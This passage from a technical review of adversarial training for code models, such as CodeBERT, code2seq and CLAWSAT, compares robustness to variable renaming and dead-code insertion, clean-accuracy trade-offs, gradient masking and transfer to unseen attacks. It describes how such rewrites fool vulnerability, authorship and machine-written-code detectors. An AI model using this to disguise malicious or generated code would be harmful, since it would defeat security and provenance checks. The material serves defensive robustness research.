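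The gains look larger in code search, where the model finds the function that matches an English description. Each search scores 1 if the model ranks the correct function first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. The table shows the mean of these scores (the mean reciprocal rank), averaged over six programming languages and multiplied by 100. Li and colleagues rewrote the functions with the three transformations that had done the most damage in Ramakrishnan and colleagues' experiments.

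| Model and training | Unmodified code | Rewritten code | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT, ordinary | 69.3 | 63.8 | 5.5 |
| CodeBERT, plain adversarial training | 69.5 | 64.7 | 4.8 |
| CodeBERT, SPACE | 70.2 | 68.3 | 1.9 |
| GraphCodeBERT, ordinary | 71.3 | 64.7 | 6.6 |
| GraphCodeBERT, plain adversarial training | 71.5 | 67.1 | 4.4 |
| GraphCodeBERT, SPACE | 72.4 | 70.3 | 2.1 |

SPACE removes about two thirds of the drop. However, this test is much weaker than MHM or ALERT, because every model faced the same rewritten functions, with no search for the ones that would hurt each model most. SPACE helps less in a similar test on answering questions about code, where GraphCodeBERT's F1 on Python falls by 4.9 points without SPACE and 3.5 with it.

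SPACE also raises scores on unmodified code in all of these tests, which is unusual for adversarial training. The largest gain is in CodeBERT's accuracy on vulnerability detection, from 62.1% to 66.0%. Part of that gain may come from a weak baseline, because Yang and colleagues' ordinary CodeBERT reached 63.8% on the same task.

None of these papers compares all the leading training methods using the same model, attack and number of adversarial programs. *A comparative study of adversarial training methods for neural models of source code* by Li, Huang and colleagues (2023) compares training methods directly.

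### Larger models in 2025 and 2026

Adversarial fine-tuning is still used for small models that face a real adversary. One example is CodeGPTSensor+, Yin and colleagues' detector of machine-written code, which uses one-off adversarial fine-tuning. Someone who submits generated code as their own has an obvious reason to disguise it.

Larger models still seem to need a defence. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) had GPT-4 rewrite programs to mislead authorship models, and checked on the programming site LeetCode that the rewritten programs still worked. CodeBERT and other models with 125 million weights were fooled less often than DeepSeek-Coder, which has 1.3 billion. That result covers only one task, but *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (2026) found that coding agents are also affected by how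 the surrounding code is structured.

Han and colleagues, who developed the voting defence ENBECOME, argue that adversarial training takes too much computation for models such as StarCoder and CodeLlama. This objection is strong for searches like ALERT, which need a thousand or so predictions per program. The largest StarCoder has about 15 billion weights, over 100 times as many as CodeBERT, so each prediction would take roughly 100 times as much computation. The objection is weaker for a method like SPACE, which only triples the computation of fine-tuning. ENBECOME's 100 runs per prediction also take more computation with a larger model.

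In *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks via Fine-tuning*, Liu, Foundjem and colleagues (2026) made 198 fine-tuned versions of six larger models that write code. They added typing errors, synonyms and rephrased sentences to the English instructions in the training data. This usually reduced the performance lost to such changes by around 4% to 6%, and lowered the share of tasks solved at the first attempt by around 1% to 3%. The method is random augmentation of instructions, with no search for the worst wording and no rewriting of programs, so the modest gain is weak evidence of what a worst-case search over programs would achieve.

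*SemRep* (2026) trains a code model on semantics-preserving transformations to teach it that differently written programs can be equivalent. *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* describes their use in safety training, where developers include automatically disguised malicious code so that a model learns to recognise it. The survey calls for provably correct transformation tools and warns that poorly chosen examples can make a model worse on ordinary code.

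No study from these two years appears to run the full min-max loop on a code model with billions of weights, using real program rewrites and repeating the search for the worst ones as the weights change. Reinforcement learning would be a natural place to try it. Developers already have such models attempt the same programming task many times and reward the attempts that pass the tests. They could present each task in several equivalent versions and train more on those the model fails. Running the tests would also show whether a rewrite had broken the program, which was not checked in most of the CodeBERT experiments.

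## Does robustness cost accuracy on unmodified code?

Adversarial training often lowers the score on unmodified code by about a point, though in several experiments it raises the score. The largest reported loss, five points for code2vec, comes from a test that could only show losses.

Results from image recognition give a reason to expect that adversarial training will lower accuracy on unmodified code. Mądry and colleagues' larger network for small colour photographs classified about 95% of unmodified pictures correctly after ordinary training, but only 87% after adversarial training. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019), which Jia and colleagues cite, argues that this trade-off can be unavoidable, because some clues that help on normal inputs are also easy for an attacker to change.

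Variable names are a clue of this kind. A model that is perfectly robust to renaming gives the same answer whatever the variables are called, so it can't be more accurate than the best model that never receives the names. If names help with a task, a perfectly robust model must therefore be less accurate on unmodified code than the best model that uses them.

Adversarial training could also improve accuracy on unmodified code. A network with limited training data picks up coincidental patterns. It might learn, for example, that methods with a variable called `tmp` are usually named `swap`, because that was true of the few examples it had. Adding rewritten copies of the training programs breaks such patterns.

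### The clean scores side by side

The table's code2vec results come from Yefet and colleagues, the type inference results from Bielik and Vechev, and the vulnerability detection results from Li and colleagues. The code2seq row and the first seq2seq row come from Ramakrishnan and colleagues, and the other seq2seq row comes from Jia and colleagues. Scores are F1 for predicting method and function names and accuracy for the other tasks.

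| Model and task | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| code2vec, method names | 100 | 94.98 | −5.02 |
| LSTM, types | 88.2 | 87.5 | −0.7 |
| DeepTyper, types | 88.4 | 87.1 | −1.3 |
| GCN, types | 82.6 | 81.9 | −0.7 |
| GNT, types | 89.3 | 88.3 | −1.0 |
| GGNN, types | 86.7 | 86.1 | −0.6 |
| seq2seq, Py150 (2020) | 34.3 | 41.8 | +7.5 |
| seq2seq, Py150 (CLAWSAT baseline) | 33.33 | 33.03 | −0.30 |
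| code2seq, four datasets | varies | varies | 0 to +2.2 |
| CodeBERT with SPACE, vulnerabilities | 62.08 | 66.01 | +3.93 |
| GraphCodeBERT with SPACE, vulnerabilities | 64.06 | 66.12 | +2.06 |

The 7.5 points are seq2seq's largest gain on any of the four datasets.

The type-inference losses are small, and for the GCN and the GNT they are only about as large as the spread between training runs. But all five networks lost accuracy, which would be fairly unlikely if adversarial training had no effect. When Bielik and Vechev added pruning and a sequence of networks, the GGNN's accuracy rose to 87.7%, a point above its ordinary version, but the GNT's fell to 86.6%, 2.7 points below its ordinary version.

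One possible cause of these losses is that Bielik and Vechev train only on the adversarial loss, while most of the other methods in the table also train on clean programs. The code2vec results are consistent with this explanation. After one-off adversarial fine-tuning, which used no clean programs, code2vec's F1 was 85.12, ten points lower than after full adversarial training. The two methods also differ in other ways, so this is only weak evidence.

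### Why code2vec could only lose points

Yefet and colleagues' test set contains only methods that the original code2vec names correctly, so that model scores 100 and no other model can score higher.

Suppose two networks each name 50 out of 100 methods correctly, and 45 of those methods are the same. If the test keeps only the 50 that the first network got right, the first scores 100% and the second 90%, although they are equally accurate. Testing on the second network's 50 would reverse the result. Keeping only the methods that the original model got right also removes any that it got wrong and adversarial training might have fixed.

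Other models in the same experiment give an idea of how large this effect is. Yefet and colleagues also retrained undefended models with smaller vocabularies, and on the filtered test set these scored 92.66 with 10,000 names, 98.00 with 50,000 and 98.99 with 100,000. The adversarially trained model's 94.98 falls within that range. A better control would be an ordinary code2vec with the full vocabulary, retrained from a different random start, but the paper doesn't include one.

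The adversarially trained model scores about four points lower than the 100,000-name model. Even this needn't be a net loss, since a network that relies less on names will probably make different mistakes from the original and may get some methods right that the original got wrong. The data are consistent with anything from a real loss of a few points to a small gain.

The adversarially trained model has a precision of 98.09 and a recall of 92.96, so it rarely adds a wrong word to a name but more often leaves one out, such as by predicting `index` for `indexOf`.

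The filter also distorts the comparison with outlier detection, which scores 97.92. Outlier detection doesn't retrain the network, so its predictions match the original network's more often than a retrained network's do. Its three-point lead over adversarial training is therefore probably too large.

### Where do the gains come from?

Most of the evidence suggests that training on varied programs raises a model's score on unmodified code, and that searching for the worst-case programs adds little or nothing to that score. On Py150, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' seq2seq model reached an F1 of 41.8 on unmodified code both when the attacker chose words by gradient during training and when it chose them at random. Training on the gradient-chosen words did make the model more robust.

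Random augmentation, however, scored 33.7, slightly below ordinary training. If variety helps, augmentation may have fallen short because it repeated the same transformed copies in every epoch. Variety could also explain code2seq's smaller gain, since its path sampling already varies the input. But eight points is a lot to attribute to variety alone, and nobody seems to have tested this.

SPACE shows a similar pattern. Random changes applied consistently to each identifier raised CodeBERT's vulnerability detection accuracy from 62.08% to 64.57%, which is 63% of the full method's gain. Here the search does add some accuracy, although each figure comes from a single run.

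If adversarial training stops a model from relying on accidental clues, it should also help on code from new sources, where those clues no longer hold. In the later version of their paper, Ramakrishnan and colleagues report that robust models did better on unseen data from other sources, but were not clearly better when trained on one programming language and tested on another.

### CLAWSAT's pre-training

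Jia and colleagues designed CLAWSAT to improve both robustness and accuracy on unmodified code. It has a pre-training stage called CLAW and a fine-tuning stage called SAT, for staggered adversarial training.

CLAW trains an encoder by contrastive learning, with different versions of the same program as the matching examples, so it needs no labels. For a program *a* and another version *b* of it, the loss is

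$$\ell(a,b) = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a, z_b)/T)}{\sum_{c \ne a} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_a, z_c)/T)}$$

Here *z* is a program's vector, sim is the cosine similarity between two vectors, and the temperature *T* is a constant. The sum runs over everything else in the batch, including *b*. The full loss averages this over both directions, from *a* to *b* and *b* to *a*.

To use invented numbers, suppose *T* is 0.5 and the batch contains two unrelated programs whose similarities to *a* are 0.2 and 0.1. If *b* has a similarity of 0.8, the loss is 0.44. If an attacker renames a variable in *b* and the similarity falls to 0.3, the loss rises to 0.91, so the encoder has more to learn from that version.

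ContraCode, an earlier method, trains on random rewrites only. CLAW uses three versions of each program: the original *P*, a randomly rewritten *P*_rand, and an adversarial *P*_adv. It minimises

$$\ell(P, P_{\text{rand}}) + \ell(P_{\text{rand}}, P_{\text{adv}}), \qquad P_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{P'} \ell(P, P')$$

For each batch, the method holds the encoder fixed and uses gradients to choose the replacement word that moves the program's vector furthest from the original. It then updates the encoder on all three versions. The attacker changes one randomly chosen site.

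To measure what pre-training alone contributes, Jia and colleagues froze the encoder and trained only the part that produces the output. On Python summarisation, the clean F1 was 25.46 with ContraCode and 25.45 with CLAW, while the robust F1 rose from 15.47 to 19.05. On Java, the clean score rose by 1.58 points and the robust score by 0.51. The adversarial version of each program therefore improved robustness without noticeably reducing accuracy on unmodified code.

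Most of this advantage disappears when fine-tuning can change the whole network. With ordinary fine-tuning on Python, CLAW leads ContraCode by only 0.29 points on clean code and 1.00 under attack. Jia and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning overwrites what the encoder has learned, and they designed SAT to prevent this.

### Staggered adversarial training

SAT trains on attacked programs only every *τ* epochs. In those epochs, it first trains on all the unmodified batches, then goes through them again, attacking the current model on each batch and training on the result.

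Jia and colleagues test the system on four tasks: summarising Python code, summarising Java code, predicting the next six tokens of a Python program, and detecting clones in Java. For the Python tasks, they pre-train on about 500,000 methods from CodeSearchNet and fine-tune on about 200,000 from Py150. The table gives clean F1 and then robust F1 for models pre-trained with CLAW, averaged over five runs. The attacker changes one site per program.

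| Task | Standard fine-tuning | Attack on every batch | Staggered, *τ* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python summarisation | 36.57 / 29.97 | 32.97 / 32.65 | 42.12 / 40.70 |
| Java summarisation | 41.23 / 33.53 | 38.86 / 36.10 | 41.77 / 38.80 |
| Python completion | 57.65 / 54.75 | 57.44 / 57.12 | 58.80 / 57.21 |
| Java clone detection | 69.63 / 68.95 | 69.40 / 69.00 | 69.73 / 69.25 |

Attacking every batch produces the expected trade-off on Python summarisation. The robust score rises by 2.68 points and the clean score falls by 3.60. The attack then hardly matters, since it lowers the model's F1 by only 0.32, but the model is less accurate to begin with. The staggered schedule instead gains 5.55 points on clean code and 10.73 under attack. (These differences come from the scores themselves, because the percentages in the paper's text don't agree with one another.)

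The staggered model also remains more robust than an ordinarily fine-tuned ContraCode model when the attacker may change five sites instead of one. Its robust F1 falls from 40.70 to 38.10, while the ordinarily fine-tuned model's falls from 28.97 to 25.14.

Of the four tasks, only Python summarisation shows a large clean gain. The gain is about half a point for Java summarisation, just over one point for completion, and 0.10 for clone detection, which is no more than the spread between runs. The size of the gain also depends on the architecture. All the models in the table are LSTMs, except that clone detection has a simple output layer. When Jia and colleagues repeated Python summarisation with a transformer, the clean score was 35.37 with standard fine-tuning, 34.23 with an attack on every batch and 36.39 with the staggered schedule. The three methods rank in the same order as before, but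 the staggered schedule's gain over standard fine-tuning is 1.02 points instead of 5.55.

Most of the improvement comes from the fine-tuning schedule, and little from CLAW's more elaborate pre-training. A ContraCode model with staggered training reaches 41.01 on clean Python code and 39.80 under attack, about a point behind CLAWSAT on each.

### Is it the timing that helps?

Jia and colleagues varied *τ* from 0.1, which denotes an attack on every batch, to 10. They found that attacking once per epoch gave a better balance than attacking every batch. They fine-tuned for 10 epochs, so *τ* = 10 allows only one adversarial pass and is similar to one-off fine-tuning.

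Their explanation is that frequent attacks move the network too far from its pre-trained weights. After fine-tuning for summarisation, the distance they measured was 208 with standard fine-tuning, 233 with the staggered schedule and 323 with an attack on every batch. These distances fit their explanation of the per-batch model's poor performance, but they don't explain why the staggered model beats the standard one, which stayed closest to the pre-trained weights.

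Describing one adversarial schedule as more frequent than the other is also problematic. At *τ* = 1, the published algorithm attacks every batch once per epoch, and so does a method that attacks each batch as it comes up in training. The difference between the schedules would then be the separate pass over clean programs.

One reason that pass could matter is that it includes clean programs. If the per-batch version trains only on attacked ones, as in Mądry and colleagues' original method, that difference alone may explain why SAT does better. The paper doesn't make clear whether it does, because it describes its adversarial baseline as following both Ramakrishnan and colleagues, who mix in clean programs, and Mądry and colleagues, who don't.

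With the extra pass, SAT at *τ* = 1 updates the weights twice per batch in each epoch, so 10 epochs include as many updates as 20 epochs of standard fine-tuning. Jia and colleagues say that 10 epochs were enough for practical convergence. Still, a standard model trained for 20 epochs would have been a useful control, especially for the LSTM on Python, where the gain is large.

The size of the trade-off is uncertain too. For ContraCode with an attack on every batch, the paper gives a clean Python F1 of 32.80 in one table and 35.88 in another. Standard fine-tuning scores 36.28, so attacking every batch lowered F1 by either 3.48 points or 0.40.

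### The contradiction on Py150

The two seq2seq rows for Py150 in the first table are hard to reconcile. With adversarial training, Ramakrishnan and colleagues' clean F1 rose from 34.3 to 41.8, while that of Jia and colleagues' model without pre-training fell from 33.33 to 33.03. The gap between the two models is therefore about one point with ordinary training and almost nine with adversarial training. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since Jia and colleagues' scores varied by only about 0.2 between runs.

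Jia and colleagues probably used the same task as Ramakrishnan and colleagues, which is predicting function names. Jia and colleagues describe their task as writing English summaries, but they built their published code on Ramakrishnan and colleagues' software, and the ordinary models in the two papers score about the same.

The training setups differ in several ways:

| | 2020 experiment | CLAWSAT's baseline |
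|---|---|---|
| Methods from Py150 | 150,000 | about 200,000 |
| Kinds of rewrite | eight | six |
| Where the attacker makes the change | the most damaging rewrite for the batch | a random site |
| New words from the attacker | once per epoch | every batch |
| Clean programs in the loss | yes, with a weight of 0.4 | unclear |
| Epochs of adversarial training | 10 | 10 in the paper, 5 in the published script |

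The timing of the attacks may explain the contradiction. The 2020 experiment refreshed its attack words only once per epoch. Outdated words make weaker attacks, so the network may have had to give up less of the useful information in names. Jia and colleagues' own results seem to support this. When they switched from attacking every batch to one pass per epoch, their clean score rose to 42.12, close to the 41.8 from 2020.

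This is an inference, and the published staggered algorithm counts against part of it. The algorithm attacks each batch with the current weights just before training on it, so its adversarial programs aren't out of date. The 2020 method and the staggered schedule both train on clean programs alongside the attacked ones. If the baseline in CLAWSAT didn't train on clean programs, that could explain the contradiction just as well as the timing does.

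The number of epochs is another possible explanation. Jia and colleagues' published scripts train an ordinary seq2seq model on Py150 for 10 epochs but run adversarial training for only 5. If the paper's scores come from these scripts, the adversarial baseline might have scored higher with the full 10 epochs. But the paper reports 10 epochs for all its downstream tasks, so the scripts may not match the final experiments.

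The remaining differences look less important. CLAWSAT's baseline has more training data, which may leave less room for improvement, but the ordinary models' scores suggest that the extra methods made little difference. CLAWSAT's attacker also lacks two of the eight rewrites, try/catch blocks and loop unrolling. Their absence seems unlikely to remove the whole gain, since the staggered version does so well with the same six.

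Jia and colleagues don't report staggered training on a model without pre-training, which would be the closest match to the 2020 experiment. If such a model also scored about 41 on clean code, pre-training would not explain the contradiction. Training it for 10 epochs with and without the clean pass, and refreshing the attacker's words either every batch or every epoch, would then separate the effect of refresh timing from that of clean programs.

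## Does the robustness hold against attacks the model was not trained on?

Robustness often extends to attacks the model was not trained on, but not reliably. Models trained against one rewrite at a time also resist five applied in a row, and models trained on attacks found by a simple search also resist those found by better searches. The gains are less dependable when the test uses a different kind of change, and one adversarially trained vulnerability detector was apparently easier to fool than an ordinary one.

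### Why a failed attack proves little

An attack tests only some of the permitted rewrites. If *S* is the set it tests, then *S* is part of *Q*, and

$$\max_{q \in S} L(w, q(x), y) \;\le\; \max_{q \in Q} L(w, q(x), y)$$

The robust score reflects only the rewrites that the attack tries, so it is an upper limit on the score in the true worst case.

Testing against attacks the model was not trained on matters most when the same search generates both the training and test programs, because the model may have adapted to the transformations that search tends to find.

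### Five rewrites instead of one

Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained their models with one rewrite per program (*k* = 1), then attacked them with sequences of five rewrites. The table shows F1 under this attack when gradients are used to choose the words.

| Model and training | Java-small | CodeSearchNet Java | CodeSearchNet Python | Py150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **seq2seq**, ordinary | 11.5 | 9.8 | 10.4 | 16.5 |
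| Random augmentation | 23.5 | 15.6 | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Adversarial, random words | 21.7 | 25.1 | 25.3 | 28.1 |
| Adversarial, gradient-chosen words | 26.3 | 29.7 | 29.4 | 33.4 |
| **code2seq**, ordinary | 15.5 | 12.1 | 15.6 | 18.2 |
| Random augmentation | 14.5 | 11.8 | 15.8 | 17.8 |
| Adversarial, random words | 22.4 | 17.6 | 17.6 | 22.1 |
| Adversarial, gradient-chosen words | 27.3 | 22.0 | 20.6 | 25.1 |

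On CodeSearchNet Java, the hardened seq2seq model keeps an F1 of 29.7, compared with 9.8 for the ordinary model. For code2seq, the scores are 22.0 and 12.1. Averaged over the four datasets, the full method gains 17.6 points for seq2seq and 8.4 for code2seq. Against a single rewrite, it gains less, 13.9 and 5.9 points.

The hardened models' advantage grows with more rewrites because the ordinary models get worse faster. From one rewrite to five, the ordinary seq2seq model loses an average of 7.6 points and the hardened one loses 3.8. For code2seq, the losses are 6.9 and 4.4. A model that has learned to ignore a stray print statement and a pointless try/catch block can apparently ignore most combinations of them.

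All five rewrites come from the list of eight used in training, though, so this tests only new combinations of familiar rewrites. The attack tried only ten of the 32,768 possible sequences, and trying fifty lowered the hardened seq2seq model's score from 29.7 to 27.4.

The smaller searches allow a crude guess at what a full search would find. Going from 10 to 20 sequences lowered the hardened model's score by 1.2 points, and going from 20 to 40 lowered it by another 0.9. If each further doubling lowered the score by three quarters as much as the one before, trying all 32,768 sequences would bring it down to about 25. If each doubling kept lowering it by 0.9, it would end near 19. The ordinary model would lose points too, so most of the gap might remain, but Ramakrishnan and colleagues report the larger samples only for the hardened model.

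### A better search through the same rewrites

Srikant and colleagues tested whether robustness to one attack carries over to another. They trained seq2seq models with two attacks, then ran three attacks on each model, changing one site per program. The "older attack" is their version of Ramakrishnan and colleagues' attack, which picks the site at random and uses gradients to choose the word. The other two also optimise the choice of site. The table gives the attack success rate as a share of output tokens, so lower is better.

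| Training | Older attack | Alternating optimisation | Alternating, with smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.87% | 23.16% | 30.25% |
| Adversarial, older attack | 17.99% | 18.87% | 19.11% |
| Adversarial, alternating with smoothing | 12.73% | 13.01% | 13.75% |

Training with the older attack cuts the strongest attack's success rate from 30.25% to 19.11%, even though training did not include the stronger one. Training with the strongest attack cuts the rate to 13.75%.

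The first column is more informative about the inner maximisation. The older attack succeeds on 17.99% of tokens against the model trained on it, but on only 12.73% against the model trained with the better search. If a model only learned to resist the search used in training, the model trained on the older attack should resist that attack best. With a weak search, much of the training apparently goes to programs that the network can already handle, and weaknesses remain that even the same search can find later.

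The better search takes far more computation. Each round has two updates, and smoothing averages the loss over ten points, so the one to three rounds that Srikant and colleagues recommend for training could take 20 to 60 gradients per program instead of one. They don't include a model trained with alternating optimisation alone, which would show whether smoothing adds enough robustness to justify the extra computation.

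The grid is harder to interpret because it doesn't show how many names the hardened models get right on unmodified programs. The researchers also test each model only on programs it names perfectly, so the three rows may describe different sets of programs.

Oddly, training on the older attack lowers that attack's success rate by only 1.9 points but lowers the strongest attack's by 11.1. Afterwards, all three attacks succeed about equally often. The model may have few weaknesses left for a better search to exploit. Or its gradients may have become less informative, which would weaken all three attacks because they all rely on gradients.

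### Could the gradients be hiding the weaknesses?

A network can lower its adversarial training loss without becoming robust. In the toy example, the gradient at the name `total` gave an estimated loss of 1.72 for `maxSeen`, while the true loss was 3.00. Training is meant to lower the true loss, but the weights could instead shift so that the estimate falls to, say, 0.30 while the true loss stays at 3.00. The search would then pick `result`, and the training loss would drop even though `maxSeen` remained as damaging as before. A test that used the same search would also miss `maxSeen`, so the model would get a good robust score.

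A search with a single gradient step is especially easy to mislead, because the gradient only has to be wrong at one point. Mądry and colleagues saw this problem, usually called gradient masking, with images. After training on single-step attacks, their larger network correctly classified about 95% of single-step adversarial images but none of those from a many-step attack.

Ramakrishnan and colleagues use a single gradient step in both training and testing, so gradient masking could in principle affect their results too. Their random-word attacks are a partial check because they don't use gradients. Against the worst single rewrite with random words, adversarial training still gains an average of 9.2 points for seq2seq and 2.8 for code2seq, which masking can't explain.

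Gradient-chosen words also still do more damage than random ones to every hardened model. If the gradients were badly masked, random words would probably do about as much damage. But hardening shrinks the difference from 6.3 points to 1.7 for seq2seq, and from 5.4 to 2.4 for code2seq. Real robustness could explain this, but so could mild masking, and a random attack that tries one word per hole will rarely find an unusually damaging one.

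For single rewrites, an exhaustive search could find the exact worst case for each stored set of sketches. Seven of the eight rewrites have a hole that can be filled with any of 15,000 vocabulary entries, so each method has about 105,000 completed versions. At the speed Ramakrishnan and colleagues report for running code2seq on finished programs, testing them all would take about half an hour per method, or a little over two days for 100 methods. The difference between the worst-case score and the usual score would show how much the gradient search misses.

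The grid from Srikant and colleagues is reassuring too. Their smoothed attack takes several steps and averages over nearby points, which should help it get past a gradient that is misleading only locally. Against the model trained on the single-step attack, it succeeds on 19.11% of tokens, barely more than the single-step attack's 17.99%. The model does not collapse as it did in Mądry and colleagues' experiment, but an attack that uses no gradients would be a stronger check.

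Such checks exist for some of the other models. Li and colleagues trained with gradients in SPACE but tested with MHM and ALERT, which use only the model's outputs, so masked gradients can't account for the lower success rates. Bielik and Vechev use no gradients in either training or testing. The hardened code2vec of Yefet and colleagues most needs a check, because its 68.80% comes from DAMP, which uses the same kind of gradient as the training did. Running MHM on that model, or trying a few thousand random names per method, would be an easy way to check whether the figure holds.

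### New attacks on hardened models

Zhang and colleagues used RNNS and MHM to attack three CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues had hardened with ALERT. The table compares the attacks' success rates with those on ordinary CodeBERT models for the same tasks.

| Task | RNNS, ordinary → hardened | MHM, ordinary → hardened |
|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | 46.5% → 12.9% | 39.7% → 28.2% |
| Authorship | 73.4% → 51.9% | 64.7% → 43.3% |
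| Vulnerability detection | 69.2% → 95.4% | 50.5% → 92.2% |

The defence holds up well on clone detection and moderately well on authorship, but on vulnerability detection it seems to have made the model easier to attack. RNNS fools the hardened detector on 95.4% of the functions it originally classifies correctly, and needs about 282 predictions per function, compared with 588 for the ordinary detector. Yet the hardened CodeBERT had correctly classified 88% of the saved adversarial programs on this task, so its accuracy on those programs was almost no guide to how well it would resist new attacks.

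The comparison may exaggerate the harm done by the defence, because something else could have gone wrong in the hardened detector's training. Zhang and colleagues don't report that detector's accuracy on unmodified code, and the ordinary and hardened models may not come from the same starting point. Even so, a detector isn't robust if renaming variables makes over 90% of its correct answers wrong.

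Adversarial training also changes the ranking of the attacks. RNNS beats MHM on all the ordinary models, but on the hardened clone detector MHM does more than twice as well as RNNS. Zhang and colleagues point out that the test is unfavourable to RNNS, because ALERT's training examples already contain names similar in meaning to the originals. RNNS also searches for similar names, whereas MHM can pick long, unrelated ones that the hardened model was probably never trained on.

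Removing RNNS's limits on similarity and length raises its success rate against the ordinary authorship model from 73.4% to 91.7%. The researchers don't report results for this unrestricted version against the hardened models, where it might well be the strongest attack.

A model that resists one attack can still be vulnerable to another, even when both only rename variables. After Zhang and colleagues retrained CodeBERT on RNNS examples for Java250, it withstood almost all MHM attacks, but ALERT succeeded nearly as often as before retraining, so testing with MHM alone would have overstated the model's robustness.

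### Rewrites that training left out

*Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* has the most systematic test of unfamiliar rewrites, though it uses plain augmentation with no search for the worst version. It covers six pre-trained models, two datasets and 11 transformations, such as renaming parameters, inserting comments and moving a function's body into a separate function. For each transformation *i*, the researchers trained a model on programs rewritten with *i* and tested it on programs rewritten with each other transformation *j*. With *N* transformations, the average change in score is

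$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i} \sum_{j \ne i} \big(\text{score}(\text{train}_i, \text{test}_j) - \text{score}(\text{train}, \text{test})\big)$$

where the second score is for ordinary training and unmodified test programs. With 11 transformations, the average covers 110 pairs.

For ordinarily trained models, transforming the test programs lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 points on one dataset and F1 by 4.3 points on the other. Training on the same transformation recovered 69% and 66% of these drops, respectively. Training on a different transformation made the drops 30% and 78% larger than they were without augmentation.

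The study attributes this to overfitting. A model trained on programs with extra comments learns to handle extra comments without learning to rely on what the code does. The study also notes that earlier tests of transfer mostly used similar attacks in training and testing, such as gradient-chosen names in training and random names in testing.

This doesn't show that adversarial training would fail in the same way. Each augmented model was trained on only one kind of transformation, while Ramakrishnan and colleagues trained on eight together. A mixture might teach a model something more general, such as to ignore code that never runs. One could test this by training with seven of the eight transformations and attacking with the one left out, repeating this for each transformation. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

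The most recent evidence comes from Duan and colleagues, who developed the STRIKE attack. They fine-tuned models once on adversarial programs from one of five attacks, then tested each model on saved programs from all five. ALERT, ITGen and BeamAttack only rename identifiers, while CODA and STRIKE also change the program's structure. The table shows CodeT5's accuracy on clone detection.

| Fine-tuned on | STRIKE programs | CODA programs | ITGen programs | BeamAttack programs | ALERT programs |
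|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITGen | 79.2% | 70.8% | 93.4% | 95.7% | 90.1% |
| BeamAttack | 82.7% | 88.7% | 97.1% | 90.3% | 90.2% |
| CODA | 85.0% | 89.8% | 85.6% | 83.7% | 84.7% |
| STRIKE | 92.2% | 90.9% | 94.2% | 89.1% | 92.6% |

Fine-tuning on ITGen's renamed programs works very well against other renaming attacks but noticeably less well against structural ones. Fine-tuning on STRIKE, which changes both names and structure, gives good results across the whole row, which suggests that training on a wider range of changes helps. But CodeGPT, another model in the same experiment, stayed between about 70% and 78% on all five sets after fine-tuning on ITGen, with no clear divide between renaming and structural attacks.

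Results are worse for vulnerability detection. On STRIKE's saved programs, the average accuracy over three models was 68.6% after fine-tuning on STRIKE, 55.4% after CODA and 50.8% after ALERT. Random guessing between the two possible answers would get about 50%, so fine-tuning on ALERT's renamed functions gave the models no real ability to handle the structural changes.

All these figures are probably too favourable, like those from the earlier experiments on saved programs, because the attacks targeted the unhardened models. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* lists failure against new attack strategies among the risks of adversarial training. None of the 2025 and 2026 studies covered here trains a model on the min-max objective and then tests it with a new attack that uses unfamiliar rewrites.

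### Unseen data and other languages

Ramakrishnan and colleagues' hardened models did better than ordinary ones on code from new sources, but not clearly better on a new programming language. Henkel ran the language test only with seq2seq, in both directions between Java and Python. The result may be weak because names are among the few things the two languages share. A Java method and a Python function that add up a list have quite different token sequences, but both may contain `total`. If a model has learned to rely less on names, less of what it learned transfers to the other language. This could cancel out whatever it gains from depending less on coincidences in its training data.

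Neither result measures performance under attack. A model can do well on new projects and still be easy to fool, so these tests can supplement a robust score but not replace it.

### What would a convincing test include?

The most useful addition would be to keep whole kinds of rewrites out of training. A model trained on renaming and inserted statements could, for example, be tested on changed loops and reordered statements. The researchers should run every attack from scratch on the finished model, and at least one attack should work without gradients. They should count the model as robust on a program only if every attack fails. In the authorship test, RNNS fooled the hardened model on 51.9% of files and MHM on 43.3%, so the share of files on which at least one of them succeeded could be anywhere from 51.9% to 95.2%.

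The test should also increase the number of attempts until the score stops falling, and check a small sample exhaustively where the set of rewrites allows it. A control model, retrained for as long on randomly rewritten programs, would show how much of the gain comes from the search. Asgari and colleagues also recommend reporting the number of queries, the running time and confidence intervals. Most of the experiments described here lack at least one of these, and many use a single training run.

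Han and colleagues prove that ENBECOME's majority vote stays the same if an attacker changes no more than a certain number of identifiers, 1.63 on average. This certified bound holds no matter how well the attacker searches, but it covers only changes to identifiers, so it doesn't guarantee robustness against an inserted print statement.
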